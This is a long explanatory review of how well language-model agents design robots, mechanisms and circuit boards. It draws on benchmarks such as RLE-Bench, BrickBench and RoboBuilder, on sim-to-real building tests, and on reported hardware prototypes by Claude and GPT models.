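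The best reply is that engineers test a machine and repair what fails. Suppose a builder can detect each failed subsystem and replace it once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success. Each subsystem then ends up working with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance that all ten work rises from about 60 per cent to more than 97 per cent. Someone has to find the faulty part and fix it without disturbing the others, which is easy for a loose wheel and much harder for a controller that resets once an hour. A designer can also limit the interactions between subsystems by using ready-made units that the manufacturer has tested together.

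The calculation shows why success on separate parts is weak evidence that a whole robot will work. It can't show how often robots designed by models fail, because the 95 per cent figure is an assumption.

### A mobile base with no margin

RLE-Bench tests some of this coupling directly by requiring an agent to submit a body and a controller that work together. Ma and colleagues evaluated eleven combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model read files and run commands. They concluded that no model consistently made sound mechanical design decisions, particularly when a choice had delayed or indirect physical effects.

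In one of the two mechanical design tasks, the agent designs a wheeled base to carry a robot arm. The same base must work unchanged with three commercial arms, and each arm has to reach 12 points on a shelf while holding a 1 kg load. A further test doubles the load. The agent has two hours to write a MuJoCo file for the base and a program that controls the reaching. The instructions list every property the base must have, but not how the tests measure them. The score for each stage is that of the worst-performing arm.

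| Stage | Share of total | GPT-6 Astra | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the structure | 15% | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Design and use of resources | 35% | 60.7 | 69.4 | 34.1 |
| Static stability | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic stability | 20% | 56.4 | 91.4 | 13.4 |
| Reaching and holding at the shelf | 15% | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0 |

All eleven combinations scored zero in the static stability stage, which concerns the margin by which a stationary robot avoids tipping over. (The text of the paper mentions nine models, but its results list eleven.) Ma and colleagues do not specify the exact test, but engineers commonly measure this margin as the horizontal distance between the robot's centre of mass and the nearest edge of the area enclosed by its wheels. The robot tips once its centre of mass passes that edge.

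An example with assumed weights shows how a reasonable choice can use up the margin. Suppose a 40 kg base carries a 20 kg arm whose centre of mass is 0.3 m in front of the middle of the base, and the arm holds 2 kg at a distance of 0.8 m. The combined centre of mass is then

x = (20 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.8) / (40 + 20 + 2) ≈ 0.12 m

in front of the middle. If the front wheels touch the floor 0.25 m in front of the middle, the margin is about 13 cm. Reducing the base to 10 kg moves the combined centre of mass to about 0.24 m, which leaves only about 1 cm. RLE-Bench rewards low mass, a compact shape and economical use of material, so an agent that pursues those goals without recalculating the balance can easily produce a base that is close to tipping.

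Some bases may have stayed upright despite scoring zero on the static test. The shelf stage also penalises tipping, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each earned 91.7 per cent of its marks. Their bases apparently coped with most of the reaching but lacked the reserve of stability that the static test required. That is still an engineering fault, because a real robot will meet uneven floors and heavier loads. Since every system scored zero, the test may also be too strict. This is hard to judge because Ma and colleagues show a reference design beside the others but give no score for it.

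The other mechanical design task is to add springs and counterweights to a small arm that a person moves by hand to steer a larger one. Scores ranged from 16.3 to 56.0. The conclusion about mechanical design rests on these two tasks, with one reported result per system on each, so small differences between models mean little.

### How fast the scores have moved

Overall scores on RLE-Bench rise steeply with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scored 24.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 in July, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64.0 in September. OpenAI's models rose from 48.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 73.4 for GPT-6 Astra in about two months. Some of the current models' failures will probably disappear quickly, so a failure today may not reflect a lasting limit.

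Mechanical design has improved more slowly. For the mobile base, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 52.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.3. Much of the gap between the first two scores comes from a rule that limits a design to 15 points if it fails a basic structural check or doesn't load. Without that rule, Opus 4.8's stage scores would have given it about 42. On the counterweight task, the three models scored 52.0, 56.0 and 49.0 in order of release, which shows no clear trend. Sceptics can fairly say that better coding has not yet brought an equal improvement in mechanical judgement, although two tasks over a few months are too little to establish a plateau.

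### Objects that look right and don't work

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined the broader question of whether objects designed by models could be assembled and used. The study tested 30 systems on 200 objects, including furniture, tools, vehicles and a few robots. A language model received the object's name and a picture, then chose or created the parts, placed them, and specified the joints, materials and order of assembly.

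The leading models did well at making objects that hold together. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions between parts and 86.7 for stability. It scored only 41.7 for joints and their movement, and 19.2 when a simulation tested whether the object could be operated. Claude Opus 5 had the best score on that last measure, 22.1. Liu and colleagues write of scores in the mid-30s, but their published results contain none that high. The models did better at planning assembly, where GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9. An oven could therefore have all its panels in the right places and a sensible order of assembly, but a door that doesn't open properly.

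Newer models had no clear advantage here. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 for operability. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 11.0, but it is also a smaller model, so its age explains only part of the difference.

Changing the instructions helped more than extra rounds of revision. When Liu and colleagues listed the functions an object needed, such as a fan head that swings from side to side, operability rose by an average of 12 points. Extra rounds of feedback and revision improved overall results by only about 2 per cent. AID-SR, by contrast, needed feedback from a physics test to produce valid designs rather than useless ones. The agents in LMBuild could already inspect and correct their work in the first round, which may explain why more rounds added so little.

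The listed functions came from Wikipedia and similar sources, so at least some of the failures were not due to a lack of tacit knowledge. The missing requirements were available as text, but the models often failed to apply them until someone stated them. This kind of failure is more encouraging for those who think models can design robots, because a detailed specification takes little effort to write. It also supports the sceptics, because deciding what a machine needs to do is part of an engineer's job.

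*BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the sceptics less support. It asked eleven coding agents to design LEGO models from 300 written descriptions. A valid design had to respect the limits on parts, contain no overlapping pieces and stay still under simulated gravity. Five of the agents produced a valid design every time. GPT-6 Astra's larger sets averaged more than 1,500 pieces, so keeping track of many parts is no longer an obstacle in itself.

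This success depended on software that found parts, joined them correctly and reported errors. Without it, only 40 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's designs were valid, and fewer than 1 per cent of those from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. The designs still matched their descriptions about as well as before, but their pieces overlapped. Human engineers also rely on software to check whether parts collide, so the models' reliance on it doesn't necessarily mean they don't understand construction. In practice, it matters more whether a good checking program exists for the machine someone wants to build. LEGO is unusually easy to check because its pieces connect in standard ways.

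Kulits and colleagues also showed people familiar with LEGO pairs of designs, one by a human and one by an agent or an earlier LEGO-generating program, and asked them to pick the human one. They chose correctly in 323 of 360 comparisons. The human designs used parts more cleverly and had better proportions and surface detail. That is a real gap in design skill, but it has little bearing on whether a machine would work, because the judges saw only pictures and the paired designs did not show the same subject. Two newer agents came too late for this comparison, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, met 94.5 per cent of the requirements in the descriptions, against 85.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

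All three benchmarks judged designs in software, so their scores can be too high or too low. Kulits and colleagues do not test how firmly LEGO pieces grip, so a model that balances in the simulator may sag or come apart when someone builds it. A mobile base that scores zero for static stability may still carry its arm safely if the loads are light and the floor is level.

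## Whether the designs work once built

Building the designs is the only way to find out how well such software scores hold up in practice. Researchers who build a few usually pick the promising ones, as Chen and colleagues did with their three continuum robots, so their successes give little idea of how the rest would have done. Nehme and colleagues at MIT avoided this problem in RoboBuilder by building every design that passed one of their crossing tasks in simulation and running it on a physical copy of the course. This is the most direct test so far of whether robots designed by language models work.

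Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues took a similar approach before language models could design robots. In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019), they used a cheap construction kit to simulate and build many simple soft robots, and measured how the gap between simulated and real behavior varied with body shape. RoboBuilder also uses a kit to make large numbers of builds affordable.

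### Ten obstacles and a box of parts

The ten obstacles are a ramp, a wall, a set of steps, a gap, a gap with a drop on the far side, a narrow bridge, a rope, a row of round bumps, a seesaw, and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each requires something different from the robot, such as grip and torque for the ramp, driving straight for the bridge, and hanging from a cord and pulling itself along for the rope. Every obstacle comes at three levels, each harder and with a shorter time limit than the last, so an agent faces 30 crossing tasks.

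For each task, the agent received the dimensions of the course, the list of parts, the building rules and 30 runs of a simulator. It had to submit a robot design and a timed list of motor commands. If nothing passed, it got 30 more runs and could design one new part as CAD code and use up to four copies of it. The agent was warned that people would build the robot and run it with the same commands, with nobody steering. After each task, it wrote a short file of lessons, which it received at the next level.

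The agents tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. For comparison, Nehme and colleagues ran two automatic searches with the same parts, simulator and number of runs. One generated robots at random, and the other was a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the better designs. They also asked each of the four models for a design in a single call, without a simulator or a program to check the building rules.

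People then assembled each passing design and filmed up to three tries. A robot counted as crossing if it reached the goal at least once. The share of these robots that failed is the reality gap in the strict sense.

### Fifteen passes and no crossings

The first version of the simulator used public data about the parts, and estimates where there was none. In an early round, 15 robots passed in this simulator. People built all 15, but none crossed in 44 total tries.

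The films showed several causes. Tyres gripped the boards less than the simulator assumed, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted away from each other, and loads shifted on slopes. The ramp robot had the same problem with grip. The other problems came from using parts that snap together, which the simulator had treated as if they could never come loose.

Nehme and colleagues had Opus 5.5 correct the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, and people made them. For example, they hung bricks from a motor held on by four studs, and the motor came off at 515 grams, or about 1.26 newtons per stud. They also filmed a small reference car to measure its speed at different power settings, and found the lowest setting at which it would start on a slope.

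The agent then compared films of real runs with simulations of the same robots at matching times, looking for effects the simulator left out. In one film, a robot's battery box had come off on a steep ramp, so the agent changed the simulator so that stud joints could release when overloaded. In another, the motor whined while the wheels stayed still, so the agent made it possible for loosely built gears to slip. It fitted its changes to one set of films and kept a change only if it also worked on a second, smaller set.

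The corrected simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 runs, including 9 of the 10 in the second set. The second set had helped to decide which changes to keep, so robots designed afterwards, which had played no part in the fitting, are a better test. Of 86 new designs that passed, 57 (66 per cent) crossed the real course.

The improvement is very unlikely to be luck. If each of the first 15 designs had had a 66 per cent chance of crossing, the probability of all of them failing would have been 0.34¹⁵, or about one in ten million. The second round used different designs, which may explain some of the improvement, but the early robots had failed in ways that the old simulator could not represent.

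| Level | Tasks (four agents) | Passed in simulation | Crossed on first build | Crossed after one redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 37 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | no redesigns |

The tasks had three levels of difficulty, and in simulation agents passed 98 per cent at level 1, the easiest, 70 per cent at level 2 and 48 per cent at level 3. Of those passes, 77, 68 and 42 per cent respectively held on the real course. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of tasks that ended in a working robot, which was 75 per cent at level 1, 48 per cent at level 2 and 20 per cent at level 3.

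The ramp results show the same pattern. All four agents designed a robot that climbed the level 1 ramp once built. None passed the level 2 ramp, even in simulation. At level 3, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed in simulation with the help of a printed part, but both robots failed once built. The agents did better in simulation at level 3 than at the easier level 2, which suggests that the outcome of a single run depends partly on chance.

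### How the robots failed

Most of the failed robots either stalled at a step, edge or wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the cord. Nehme and colleagues attribute the failures to causes including slightly lopsided robots, drivetrains assembled too tightly, bent frames, badly timed commands and parts that came loose. A simulator that always starts from a perfectly assembled robot cannot predict some of these failures, however accurate its friction values are.

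A robot counted as successful if it crossed at least once in three tries. A stricter rule would have lowered the success rate less than one might expect, because most robots must have either worked fairly consistently or failed consistently. At levels 1 and 2, 68 per cent of individual tries succeeded. If every robot had had that same chance on every try, about 97 per cent (1 − 0.32³) would have crossed at least once, but only 73 per cent did. Whether a robot crossed therefore usually depended on its design or on that particular build.

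Robots with fewer pieces were more likely to cross. In a random pair of one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed had fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. This fits the sceptics' argument that if each part has a small chance of failing, a robot with more parts is more likely to fail. But harder obstacles also tend to need bigger robots, which may explain some of the difference. The agents had no reason to economise on pieces, and the median passing design used 2.6 times as many as the smallest passing design for the same task.

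### From spinning wheels to a crossing

The level 2 bumps are a row of round rods across the robot's path. Opus 5.5 designed a spoked-wheel robot that crossed them in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against one of the rods and it did not get across.

The team sent the films back to Opus 5.5 in a new session, along with the original design and a tool for viewing the real and simulated runs side by side. The agent had to write a failure record before it could run another simulation. The record listed at least five timed events for each try, what every motor was doing, at least three differences between film and simulation, and the part responsible.

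Opus 5.5 concluded that the simulator gave hard plastic too much grip on the rods, and lowered the friction coefficient from 0.387 to 0.30. Under the ramp formula, μ ≥ tan θ, this reduces the steepest slope on which a plastic spoke can hold from 21 degrees to about 17. The surface of a round rod gets steeper with distance from the top, so the lower value leaves a narrower strip on which a spoke can land without slipping. This calculation leaves out the push from the robot's other wheels.

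An agent could easily alter a simulator to produce whatever failure it needed, so Nehme and colleagues restricted the corrections. An agent could change up to two parameters, add one and write up to 150 lines of code, but it could not write a rule that applied only to one course, design or part. They accepted the correction only if the old robot then failed in simulation as it had on film, which it did with the lower friction.

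The agent then designed a new robot that moved on whegs, which are wheels with spokes that act as legs. Motors drove the whegs through worm gears, which reduce speed and increase torque. The design had to pass the usual simulations and then at least three of five more, in which the program varied the motors' strength and speed and started the legs up to 30 degrees out of position. People built the robot, and it crossed the bumps.

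The lower friction value may have led the agent to the new mechanism, or seeing the wheels spin may have been enough. Nehme and colleagues did not test the two separately, and they attribute the gains from this process mainly to redesign after watching the failure.

### How much of the gain came from the videos

Across levels 1 and 2, agents turned 13 of 18 real-world failures into successful crossings after one round of redesign. This raised the share of simulated passes that held up in the real world from 73 to 93 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra recovered from all of their failures. When a robot had got partway over an obstacle, agents usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven robots redesigned this way crossed. They usually adjusted the existing machine if it had barely started, which worked for five robots out of seven.

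A second attempt would have raised the rate even if the agents had learned nothing. If any fresh design had a 73 per cent chance of holding, the probability that at least one of two would hold is

1 − 0.27² ≈ 0.93

which is exactly the figure that the team observed. On this evidence alone, the videos might have added nothing.

The results for individual obstacles suggest instead that the agents learned from what went wrong. Thirteen of the 18 failures happened on the rope, the steps and the wall, where only 7 of 20 first designs had crossed. A fresh design for one of those obstacles would presumably have had about a one in three chance of crossing, but 8 of the 13 robots that failed there crossed after being redesigned. The numbers are small, though, and the redesigns also had to pass a stricter set of simulations, which may also have helped. A comparison group of agents that redesigned their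 robots without seeing the films would have shown whether the agents learned from the failures.

The redesigns also ran on the same course where the originals had failed. As Nehme and colleagues acknowledge, the 93 per cent figure measures recovery from a known failure. It does not show that an agent's next robot, designed for an obstacle new to the agent, would be more likely to work.

### Prior knowledge and iteration

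Neither automatic search passed any task with 30 simulations. With 300 simulations each, they passed 3 of 20 attempts at level 1. They built only vehicles on wheels or treads, whereas the agents also designed trolleys that hang from the cord, printed hoops, walking machines and a wheel that vaults the wall. The instructions encouraged this variety by stating that wheels were not required and asking for a "smart, innovative robot".

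The searches' score of zero overstates the agents' advantage, because 30 simulations are very few for this kind of search. The genetic algorithm kept six designs at a time, so it had about five rounds to improve them. Lipson and Pollack's program ran roughly 100,000 trials. Nehme and colleagues describe the searches as a reference point, not as the strongest possible. The comparison does show that the agents need far fewer attempts. Opus 5.5 passed its tasks after a median of 8.5 simulations, and only prior knowledge of mechanisms can plausibly explain so short a search.

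Prior knowledge was rarely enough by itself. In a single call, Opus 5.5 passed 2 of the 30 tasks and the other three models passed one each. With the simulator and the rule checker, Opus 5.5 passed 24. Some single-call designs may have failed because of a misplaced pin rather than a bad idea, since the model could check neither. Similarly, in BrickBench, most of GPT-6 Astra's LEGO designs became invalid without the software that joined the parts.

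The agents' working records suggest that knowledge supplies a workable concept and repeated simulation removes the errors in it. Their first design for a task typically contained at least half of the parts in the version that eventually passed. Two thirds of the later steps adjusted the same machine, and only 4 per cent switched to a different concept. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57 per cent of its runs. Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas and passed the fewest tasks.

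Sticking with the first concept hurts agents when that concept is wrong. Agents that never passed a task changed concept in fewer than 5 per cent of their steps and went a median of 33 simulations without improving, by which point a human engineer would probably have tried something else. Switching to a new kind of machine improved agents' best progress three to four times as much as another adjustment did.

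RoboBuilder did not include human engineers for comparison, so it does not establish whether 66 per cent is a good result. Engineers given the same box of parts, 30 simulations and no chance to handle the pieces might also have had a third of their robots fail on the first build. *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022), an earlier paper on automatic design, did include a human comparison, and reports that a program that optimised a soft robot's body and gait together beat an expert's design. RoboBuilder shows only that its agents did much better than a weak search.

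### One robot for every obstacle

Most useful machines have to meet several requirements at once. To test whether agents could design such a machine, Nehme and colleagues asked each one for a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles at level 1. The robot's body had to stay the same, but the agent could write a separate list of commands for each course. Each agent had 300 simulations and had to design the whole structure as printed parts.

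| Agent | Single tasks passed in simulation (of 30) | Of those, crossed on first build | All-purpose robot, simulated (of 10) | All-purpose robot, real (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Each agent had passed nine or ten of these obstacles with separate robots, but the all-purpose robots crossed only 20 to 60 per cent of the real ones. The obstacles have conflicting requirements. The bumps require a body high off the ground, the bridge wheels that are close together, the wall a long reach, and the rope a light chassis that can hang from above. An engineer has to compromise or add a mechanism that changes the robot's shape, and none of the four agents satisfied every requirement.

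Dividing the work helped a little. Nehme and colleagues assigned one agent to each obstacle and had another combine their designs into a single robot. In the best of several versions, three of the four models designed robots that crossed seven of the ten obstacles in simulation. But the researchers ran each version only once, and in the first, the number of obstacles Opus 5.5's robot crossed fell from five to two. These results support the sceptics' claim that integrating the parts is harder than getting them to work separately. However, nobody has shown that a single robot made from these parts can cross all ten obstacles, so the task may have no complete solution.

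Two of the all-purpose robots did better on the real course than in simulation. Opus 5.5's robot crossed the bumps and GPT-6.1 Sol's crossed the gap with a drop, though each had failed that obstacle in simulation. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a report from a research workshop, notes that faults found in simulation often do not occur in the field. The single-obstacle tests could not show whether the simulator had wrongly failed a design, because people built only the designs that had passed in simulation.

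### What the experiment left out

People did all the physical work, which took an estimated 240 hours for 135 robots, not counting about 106 hours of printing. The team based this estimate on timings from a single 125-piece robot, which imply that the median design takes just under two hours to build and test. If each new design has the same independent chance p of working, a user needs 1/p builds on average to get a working robot. That is 1.3 builds at level 1 and 2.4 at level 3, where getting a working robot of median size would take about four and a half hours of work.

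A failed build is a small setback with a kit, so even the level 3 results look useful. The same failure rate would be a much bigger problem for a machine whose parts take weeks to make. The kit also prevents many possible faults. Its pieces have known shapes, fit together on an 8 mm grid and come apart without damage, and a program can check every joint before anyone builds the robot. An engineer who designs a bracket from sheet metal or chooses a bearing gets much less help.

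The robots had no sensors, so they could not correct a small error in direction on the bridge or notice that a wheel had slipped. Sensors might have prevented some failures, but the agents would have had to choose them, wire them and write code that reacts to them, and could have made mistakes at each step. It is not known whether adding sensors would raise or lower the success rate.

Each agent attempted each task once, and people built each design once. The four agents' results on the real courses are too close to rank. Opus 5.5 did best in simulation, while GPT-6 Astra had the most real crossings, 17 against 15. The level 3 figure is based on 19 robots, so the usual statistical formula gives a range of about 23 to 64 per cent for the true rate.

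The 66 per cent figure applies to designs that only had to pass. Nehme and colleagues also asked the agents to make their designs as light or as fast as possible, but did not build these versions. In simulation, the agents typically cut mass by 30 to 48 per cent, depending on the agent, and the fastest robots took between a fifth and three fifths of the original time. These optimised designs are the most likely to depend on the simulator's mistakes, because cutting mass to the minimum also reduces the margin that protects a robot from a weak joint or a slippery board.

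Human labour also limits how often agents can learn from real tests. *ENPIRE* describes a system in which coding agents reset a scene, run a robot, check the outcome and improve the control program themselves. These agents work only on the control program, though, so testing a new body would still require another way to build it.

### A test for a machine of practical use

RoboBuilder largely settles whether current agents can design small robots from a kit for a single, well-defined obstacle. They can, and about two thirds of the designs that pass a well-calibrated simulator will work once built. The result leaves open whether models can design a farm robot or a warehouse cart, because such a machine has to do its job many times, in places its designer has not measured.

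Success is hard to define for machines like these. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into several parts, including an objective gap, which arises when the simulator counts a result as a success that would be a failure in practice. For example, a part might be pushed to the right depth but not stay in place. RoboBuilder's test passes a robot that crosses a gap once in three tries, but a cart that delivered one load in three would be useless.

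Reliability takes many trials to establish. If a machine completes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three successful runs therefore show almost nothing. To show that a cart fails less than once in a hundred deliveries, testers would have to see it complete about 300 in a row.

The trials should also take place outside the laboratory. *Software Engineering for Robotics* calls field testing "still the gold standard", because faults appear in the field even after extensive simulation. Robots designed automatically, without a language model, have passed such a test. At Northwestern University, a program evolved robots from modules that each contain a motor, a battery and a circuit board. People assembled the best designs, which crossed gravel, mud, sand and tree roots without help, according to Live Science's *AI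 compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*. The researchers had designed the modules, however, so the program only had to decide how to connect them.

A convincing experiment would start with a job somebody needs done, such as carrying 10 kg boxes around a building. Agents would design the complete machine, including its sensors and circuits, using parts from ordinary suppliers' catalogues. Human engineers would design their own with the same requirements, budget and simulator. People not involved in the design would build every machine from its written instructions. The machines would then work for several weeks in a building none of the designers had seen, while the researchers recorded deliveries, failures and hours of repair.

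If the agents' machines did about as well as the engineers', it would be hard to deny that models can design useful robots for people to build. If they passed in simulation but needed several rebuilds, or worked for a day and then shook themselves apart, the sceptics would be right that most of the work still lay ahead. The agents' first machines may well be worse but catch up after one or two rounds of repair and redesign. The practical value of the designs would then depend mainly on how much each round costs.

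## Whether models can design the circuits and write the control code

RoboBuilder did not test circuit design or feedback control, and a cart that delivers boxes for weeks would need both. The evidence on these comes from other work, much of it by the companies that sell the models.

### From a datasheet to a circuit board

Circuit design starts with datasheets, in which chip makers list the voltages a chip tolerates, what each pin does and which supporting parts it needs. The designer uses these to draw the schematic. The designer then decides where each component sits on the board (placement) and draws the copper tracks between components (routing), usually on several layers because tracks on the same layer can't cross. Software checks the spacing and looks for missing connections. A factory makes the board from the finished files, an assembler solders on the parts, and somebody loads the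 firmware, the program that runs on the device's own chip.

A correct schematic can still lead to a bad board. Suppose the ramp robot's motor draws its current through a copper track 10 cm long, 0.25 mm wide and 0.035 mm thick, which is a common thickness. With ρ as the resistivity of copper, the resistance of the track is

R = ρ l / (w t) = (1.7 × 10⁻⁸ Ω m × 0.1 m) / (0.00025 m × 0.000035 m) ≈ 0.19 Ω

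If the motor draws 3 A as it starts, the track loses about 0.6 V, a tenth of a 6 V battery's voltage, and a controller on the same track may reset. A track ten times as wide would lose only 0.06 V, but the schematic would be the same.

Language models first became useful for the written part of this work. JITX, which sells circuit-design software, tried the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 in *Testing generative AI for circuit board design*. It found them good at writing code and extracting data from datasheets, but warned that one missing detail can make a design fail.

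Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* reports that this work improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to write reference designs, the standard circuits that surround a particular chip. Laying out the board was still too hard for models at the time.

### Three devices designed by Claude

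In November 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger result. *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all of which worked without any fixes to their circuitry. A Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, gives the details and identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.2.

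The team gave Claude a short instruction for each device. For the speakerphone, they asked for a disc that connects to a computer by USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna built into the board. Claude wrote the specification, drew the schematic, placed the components and routed the tracks. It also designed a case for 3D printing, wrote the firmware and listed parts that US distributors stocked. Each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day.

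Claude had no connection to test equipment or to the machines that make boards, so Diode's engineers did all the building and testing. Diode made the boards directly from Claude's files, assembled them and ran the firmware as Claude directed. Otherwise, its staff typed brief instructions, such as "continue" or "tidy the schematic", and occasionally asked a question.

Anthropic thinks the biggest improvement over the previous year was in geometry. Earlier models put supporting parts too far from their chips or pointed connectors the wrong way. Diode's PCB Gym test removes the layout from existing boards and has a model redo the placement and routing. Fable 5.2 scored 69 per cent, against 25 per cent for Fable 5. This comparison skips an intermediate release, Fable 5.1.

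Claude also revised its own work more than older models did. According to Diario TI, Diode had used older models over the previous year to design many boards that were 95 per cent complete but unusable, because the models rarely revised placements that left no room for the last tracks. Fable 5.2 erased and redrew the hub's connections dozens of times. The hub had a connector with 100 pins, and the routing tool in KiCad, a widely used board-design program, needed guidance for every track. Claude wrote its own routing program in about half an hour, which laid each long track in about a second.

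Some problems involved the case as well as the board. In the hub, sound would have reached a microphone through a duct 25 mm long. A duct with a microphone closing one end resonates at roughly

f = c / (4L) = 343 m/s / (4 × 0.025 m) ≈ 3,400 Hz

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the duct. That frequency lies within the range of speech, so the duct would have distorted voices. Claude proposed a wedge-shaped case that shortened the ducts to about 10 mm and raised the resonance to about 8.9 kHz. It also noticed that the speakerphone's board could not go straight down into its case, because the mute switch hit the wall, and told the assembler to tilt the board by about 25 degrees. Sceptics expect models to miss this kind of interaction between parts, so these two cases count against them more than the test scores do.

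The three devices are prototypes. Nobody has put them through electrical validation, antenna tuning, thermal tests or certification, and Claude did not design them for mass production. The speakerphone still worked after weeks of use, but Anthropic does not know how the devices will hold up over longer periods.

This account also comes from the developer, Anthropic, which has a commercial relationship with Diode. Diode built the prototypes and wrote one of the tests. Three successes out of three are encouraging but statistically weak evidence. A process that worked only 37 per cent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), and even that calculation assumes that Anthropic reported every device it tried.

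### Tests by other people

OpenAI's comparable project went less smoothly. Two employees used GPT-6 Astra to design a device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent, as a side project that took less than a week. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*, an Italian trade report, says the employees steered the revisions but never edited the files. When the design reached the manufacturer, it broke some limits on tolerances and on what the available machines could make, and it lacked details that the assemblers needed. After several revisions, an outside supplier produced a small batch in less than a month.

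OpenAI has also promoted Astra's ability to turn a finished schematic into a fully routed board. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) describes a check of that claim with EEBench, a set of electrical-engineering tasks for AI agents. Astra scored 69.3 per cent, plus or minus 10 points, close to Claude Opus 5's score. The developers of Atopile, a board-design tool intended largely for such agents, run the benchmark and so have an interest in how people see the field, but they still concluded that agents are far from replacing hardware engineers. Posch adds that making a quick prototype is a different job from designing a production board, which has to cope with unusual conditions and pass review by several engineers.

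BenchCAD comes from university researchers and has the least obvious commercial interest behind it. Version 2.0 includes 100 private problems. In some, the model has to work out the connections on an existing circuit board, and the rest concern mechanical parts and assemblies. In results from October 2026, Astra scored 0.59 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41. When a type of part in an assembly scored zero, the model had usually got its shape right but its position wrong. GPT-4o had the same weakness when Sontakke and colleagues asked it for the coordinates of joints.

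One of Astra's circuit errors would have short-circuited the power supply in a real device. On a board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply and ground into a single connection. Innovation Post reports that the models had not run checks for short circuits or missing connections, although ordinary design software can perform them. The task was to reconstruct a circuit rather than design one, but the same mistake in a new design would also produce a board that doesn't work if nobody checked for it.

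Newer models appear to do better. OpenAI claims a score of 0.875 on BenchCAD for an unreleased model, and Anthropic claims 83.5 per cent for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1 of the benchmark, nearly double the score of Fable 5.1. Scores on the two versions may not be comparable.

TecnoAndroid's *Claude Fable 5 progetta una PCB* describes how a hobbyist on Reddit had Claude Fable 5 design a board for a small controller, four buttons and an electronic-paper display. The user made no manual changes and relied on the model to fix every fault found before production. The finished device worked, although the model repeatedly chose the wrong components and cost about €390 to use, three times the €130 price of five assembled boards. One success that a user chose to post online is weak evidence of the usual result, but it shows that people outside the developers' staff can also get working hardware from the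 models.

### What a robot's board would add

None of Anthropic's three devices has to move itself or carry a load. A robot's electronics must supply large currents to the motors, get rid of the heat and protect the controller from voltage spikes when the motors switch off. The tests that Anthropic's prototypes have not yet had, such as thermal tests, therefore matter more for a robot's circuit board than for these devices.

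Many robots don't need a custom board, however. Shops sell motor drivers and controllers as finished modules, and the robot gorilla that Li and colleagues built used nothing else. When Svensson (2026) asked for a music synthesiser in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude based the design on a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made audio computer. For a small robot, the model has to choose compatible modules and wire them correctly. This is easier than laying out a board, but GPT-5.5 often failed to choose compatible parts when Wilhelm and colleagues gave it no way to check them. Custom boards matter when a robot has little room inside or when someone wants to make many copies cheaply. For one-off machines, circuit design no longer looks like the main obstacle.

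### Programming a robot dog

Control software usually has several layers. The lowest layer sets the current in each motor many times a second and, in a legged robot, keeps the machine upright. The layer above it accepts commands such as to walk forward at a given speed, and the top layer decides where to go. Commercial robots normally come with the lower layers already written.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helped people program the top layer. Such studies measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little experience with robots were randomly split into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They first used the manufacturer's hand controller, then wrote their own program to steer the robot,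 and finally tried to make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim online, rejected the easiest method and made so little progress that the organisers gave it a hint. The other team was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position, but its program showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the Claude team's showed live video.

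The day also showed the danger of open-loop control. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. The people on the team had made the arithmetic mistake, but a program that checked the distance sensor as the robot walked would have stopped the robot in time.

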